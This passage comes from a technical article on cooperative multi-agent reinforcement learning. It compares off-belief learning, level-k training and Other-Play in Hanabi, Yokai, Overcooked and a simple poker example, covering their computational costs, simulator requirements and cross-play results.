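| Synchronous k-level, five levels | 5 | 24 hours | 240 |
| SyKLRBR, five levels and a best response | 6 | 24 hours | 288 |

Synchronous training therefore shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Cui and colleagues showed in *Off-Team Learning* that off-belief levels can also train in parallel. By these rough figures, off-belief learning uses two or three times as many GPU-hours as SyKLRBR, though GPU-hours on different processors aren't strictly comparable. Both use far less computation than piKL3, the agent based on human games, which took 21,000 GPU-hours just to generate games for its improved human model.

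Newer simulators run on the GPU and are much faster. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, built one for Yokai, a cooperative game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. A turn has four steps, in which the player privately looks at two cards, one after the other, moves a card, and then reveals or places a hint card. With nine cards and two players choosing actions at random, the simulator runs at about 559,000 steps per second.

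At that speed, the billion steps of a training run would take half an hour. The actual runs took 6 to 12 hours on one GPU, so most of the time probably goes into running and updating the networks, and a faster simulator wouldn't save much time.

Off-belief learning also adds simulated steps, because every learning target needs a copy of the game that runs until the player's next turn. This takes two steps in two-player Hanabi. In Yokai it takes 8 steps with two players and 16 with four, so a full two-player game of 32 steps can require about 250 extra steps. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested off-belief learning only with two players, partly because of the extra computation and partly because the results were poor.

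### A simulator that accepts sampled states

The game can be copied only if the simulator can continue from a state generated by the belief model. Many driving simulators replay recorded traffic and would not meet this requirement. If the belief model places a pedestrian behind a parked van where the recording had none, the recorded cars can't react, so the copy gives the wrong reward for driving on.

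The simulator must also change what the partner remembers. Suppose Alice looked at a Yokai card earlier and saw blue, but Bob's belief model now samples a board on which that card is green. In the copy, Alice has to respond as if she had seen green. This is easy in Hanabi, where Alice can still see all of Bob's cards.

In Yokai, players see a card briefly and then have to remember it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a memory aid that keeps showing players the colours they have seen. They added the aid to separate coordination problems from memory problems, but it also puts all of Alice's private knowledge back into her current view. Without the aid, they probably couldn't have used the Hanabi network design for off-belief learning so directly.

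### A belief that a network can learn

The belief model learns from simulated games, where the hidden cards are available for training. Records of real events often lack this kind of hidden information. For example, a log of human driving records where each car went but not which pedestrians its driver noticed, so a network can't learn from it to predict what other drivers know.

Even with a perfect simulator, the training games have to include the positions that matter, which random Hanabi games rarely do.

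The number of possible states matters less than how hard it is to work out what each move implies about the state. Nine Yokai cards in three colours can be arranged in only 1,680 ways, compared with several million possible hands in Hanabi. But Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that Yokai's rules let players place misleading hints, so the belief model has to learn how reliable they are.

### An agreed order of moves

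When players move at the same time, all designers have to put the moves in the same order. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway together, and a collision is much worse than waiting. The robot treated as second waits in case the other goes, and the first goes through. But if each designer treats their own robot as first, both go and collide. A rule such as "the robot on the right goes first" would prevent this, but the designers would have to agree on it beforehand.

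### Actions that reveal something by the rules

In the pet game, Alice can remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, and level-1 players earn 5. Without that option, the task provides no grounded way to communicate. Alice can only turn the light on or off, or end the game for 1. If she uses the light, Bob has to guess the pet, for 10 if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5.

As before, a level-1 Bob learns nothing from the light and quits for 0.5, so Alice ends the game for 1.

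Higher levels do not improve play here. At a temperature of 0.1, a level-1 Alice still uses the light in about 1.2% of games. She uses it equally often for a cat and a dog, because Bob is equally likely to guess either pet and the light is worth the same to her in both cases. A level-2 Bob who assumes the light came from a level-1 Alice still assigns each pet a probability of 50%, so level 2 and every later level are identical to level 1.

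A pair with an agreed code earns 10, but two agents with codes from separate training runs earn about 0 on average. Strangers can therefore expect at most 1 if nothing connects the light to either pet.

People can often find such a connection. If the switch had a picture of a dog on it, most people would probably turn it on for dogs. Economists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Zero-shot coordination assumes that players can't rely on shared labels, so Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude focal points, and an off-belief agent would ignore the picture.

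Like the light, Yokai's hints aren't tied to what a player knows. The rules allow a player to put a hint card on any card that doesn't have one yet, whatever its colour, so a random player's hints reveal nothing about the card underneath. Unlike the light, though, a correct hint adds a point to a winning score and a wrong one subtracts a point. A level-1 player who knows a card's colour should therefore hint truthfully to earn the point, and a level-2 partner can then learn to trust the hint. A task without grounded signals can still support conventions at higher levels if the rewards give players a reason to act differently depending on what they know.

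### When everyone can see everything

Methods for handling hidden information help little in tasks where the players can see everything. In Overcooked, a video game researchers often use to study cooperation, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a kitchen both can see in full. Their difficulty is choosing between equally good plans.

Suppose two cooks, Alice and Bob, each hold an onion. There are two empty pots, and the cooks finish sooner if they fill the same one first. If they took turns, Alice would put her onion in either pot and Bob would add his to the same one. Level 1 of off-belief learning finds this solution because it solves any fully visible game in which players take turns.

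In Overcooked the cooks move at the same time, so choosing a pot is like the earlier matching game. Exact off-belief policies pick at random, so the cooks choose different pots half the time, and have a one in eight chance of doing so three times in a row. Trained networks that always take the highest-valued action could do worse, because each run might develop a slight preference for one pot, and cooks from two runs with opposite preferences would keep filling different pots.

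The cooks already know all the facts, so better beliefs about hidden facts can't fix this. They need experience of what other cooks tend to do, and many researchers provide it by training an agent with a varied population of partners. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) created what they report as the most varied population for Overcooked so far. But variety alone wasn't the best predictor of success with new partners. A population helped more if it led the agent to model what its partners were doing.

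*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the task instead. The agent trains with a single partner on tasks from programs that can generate billions of solvable coordination problems. A habit that works in only one task helps little across so many, so training favors more general ways of cooperating.

### Getting to know a partner

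In a long interaction, players can learn each other's habits as they go. Suppose Alice names a colour only when the card is playable. Bob starts out believing that one partner in ten does this, and that colour hints from everyone else concern a playable card only 22% of the time, as in the earlier green card example. He then sees three colour hints in a row that turn out to concern playable cards. The probability that Alice follows the rule is now

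$$\frac{0.1 \times 1^3}{0.1 \times 1^3 + 0.9 \times \left(\frac{2}{9}\right)^3} \approx 91\%.$$

For Bob, the chance that the next such card is playable has risen from 30% to 93%.

A level-1 off-belief agent would still put it at 22%, because it doesn't treat successful hints, however many, as evidence about this particular partner. Higher levels replace $\pi_0$ with a better policy, but that policy is also fixed. Even if the agent could identify Alice's habits from her past moves, it wouldn't expect her to keep them.

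This can lose many points. Suppose two players play the pet game without a barrier 20 times, and both see the pet at the end of each round. Off-belief agents end every round at once and earn 20 points in total. If two people play instead, Alice might turn the light on in the first round. Bob doesn't know what it means and quits for 0.5 points, but then he sees that "on" meant a dog. If Alice keeps to this code and Bob trusts it, they earn 10 points in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 190.5.

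They could still go wrong, since Bob has to guess that Alice will repeat her choice instead of switching. Treutlein and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their two-round lever game. But guessing that Alice will repeat her choice seems much easier than guessing what the light means, and if the guess is wrong, the players find out after one round.

SyKLRBR may learn some of this adaptation from its mixed training partners, but they all come from one hierarchy, so their behavior varies only narrowly.

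### Off-belief learning in Yokai

Ruhdorfer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their Yokai agents are the first use of off-belief learning outside Hanabi, presumably not counting the pet game. They trained twelve runs of each method on the nine-card version, with the memory aid.

A team wins if all cards of each colour are connected at the end. It can score more by ending the game early, because it gets 5 points for every hint card it never turned over, but it gets nothing or loses points if the cards aren't connected by colour. A team that uses all its hints correctly and never ends early gets only 4 points. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7 points, which is a rough guide to a good score.

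| Method | Own partners | Cross-play | Cross-play games won by ending early |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| PPO with a high entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 43% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 47% |

In cross-play, off-belief learning beats only plain self-play. Other-Play does best, although it trails off-belief learning in Hanabi. Extra levels raise off-belief learning's score with its own partners, but all five levels score between 2.1 and 2.8 in cross-play, with uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.3 and no clear trend.

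The gap at level 1 is the most surprising result, because in theory there is only one level-1 policy. In Hanabi, pairing policies from different training runs changes the score by no more than 0.1 points, but in Yokai it lowers the score by more than 40%. Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave explaining the results to future work, though they mention that misleading hints make beliefs harder to learn.

That difficulty can't easily explain the gap at level 1. If $\pi_0$ is random, as in Hanabi, neither hints nor moves reveal anything about hidden colours, so the correct belief gives equal probability to every arrangement that fits the cards a player has seen. This should be one of the easiest beliefs for a network to learn. A basic programming mistake also seems unlikely, because some of the same researchers built JAX-OBL, whose Hanabi agents agree almost perfectly.

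In cross-play, Other-Play scored 4.8 when the researchers rotated the board at random during training, whether or not they also shuffled the colours, and 2.1 when they shuffled only the colours. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from private habits about where on the board to gather the cards. Everyone can see where the cards lie, so this is close to the problem of the two pots. Off-belief learning changes how agents interpret past moves, but separately trained networks may still prefer different parts of the board. Training off-belief agents on rotated boards would test this guess.

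Larger versions of Yokai can't yet separate the methods. With the original 16 cards, even agents that trained together scored 0.

Nobody seems to have tried level-k training in Yokai. The level-1 agent would probably have little to learn from because, as in Hanabi, it would hardly ever win with a random partner. At the start of each turn, the partner can look at one of nine cards or end the game, so it would end the game about one turn in ten. Within its four turns, it would end roughly a third of games this way, usually long before the cards are sorted. It would also put hints on cards at random, and a card with a hint on it can't move again.

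### Robots and road traffic

Off-belief learning had not been tested in robotics or driving before Ruhdorfer and colleagues' 2026 paper, if they are right that nobody had used it outside Hanabi. Level-k training has been tested on a slightly wider range of tasks, from laser tag to the simple matching and meeting tasks in *ConventionPlay*, but these are still far from controlling a real machine.

Suitable test environments are starting to appear, such as *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026), a fast simulator for assistive robotics in which two agents with different bodies work together in three dimensions. A robot arm can move in any direction by any amount, whereas a Hanabi player has 20 actions and a Yokai player about 1,000. The original off-belief agents compare the values of all available actions, which is impossible when the actions are continuous. JAX-OBL adjusts action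 probabilities directly, so it would be easier to adapt. The designer would still need a belief model for whatever the robots can't see.

### Players with opposing interests

In Hanabi, Yokai and the pet game, players share a reward. Hu and colleagues suggest extending off-belief learning to competitive games as future work. A small poker example shows why the method would need to change.

There are 10 chips in the pot. Alice's hand is strong or weak with equal probability, and Bob's is in between. Alice can check, in which case the better hand wins the pot, or she can bet 10 more. If she bets, Bob can fold and let her have the pot, or pay 10 to call, after which the better hand wins everything. Each player now maximises their own winnings, and the temperature is close to zero.

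At level 1, Bob assumes that Alice bets at random. Calling is then worth $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to him, so he calls. Alice expects this and bets only with strong hands. At level 2, Bob has learned that a bet means a strong hand, so he folds. Alice now expects him to fold, so she also bets with weak hands. At level 3, a bet no longer signals strength, so Bob calls again, which makes Alice stop bluffing.

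| Level | Alice with a weak hand | Bob after a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks | Calls |
| 2 | Bets | Folds |
| 3 | Checks | Calls |
| 4 | Bets | Folds |

The levels alternate forever, and an opponent who knows Bob's level can exploit him. In equilibrium, Alice bluffs with half of her weak hands and Bob calls half of her bets, which are also the averages over the levels in the table. To use such averages in training, Hu and colleagues propose training the belief model on a mixture of earlier levels and drawing the partner's simulated move at random from those levels. They expect this could make the method converge to an equilibrium, but haven't tested it.
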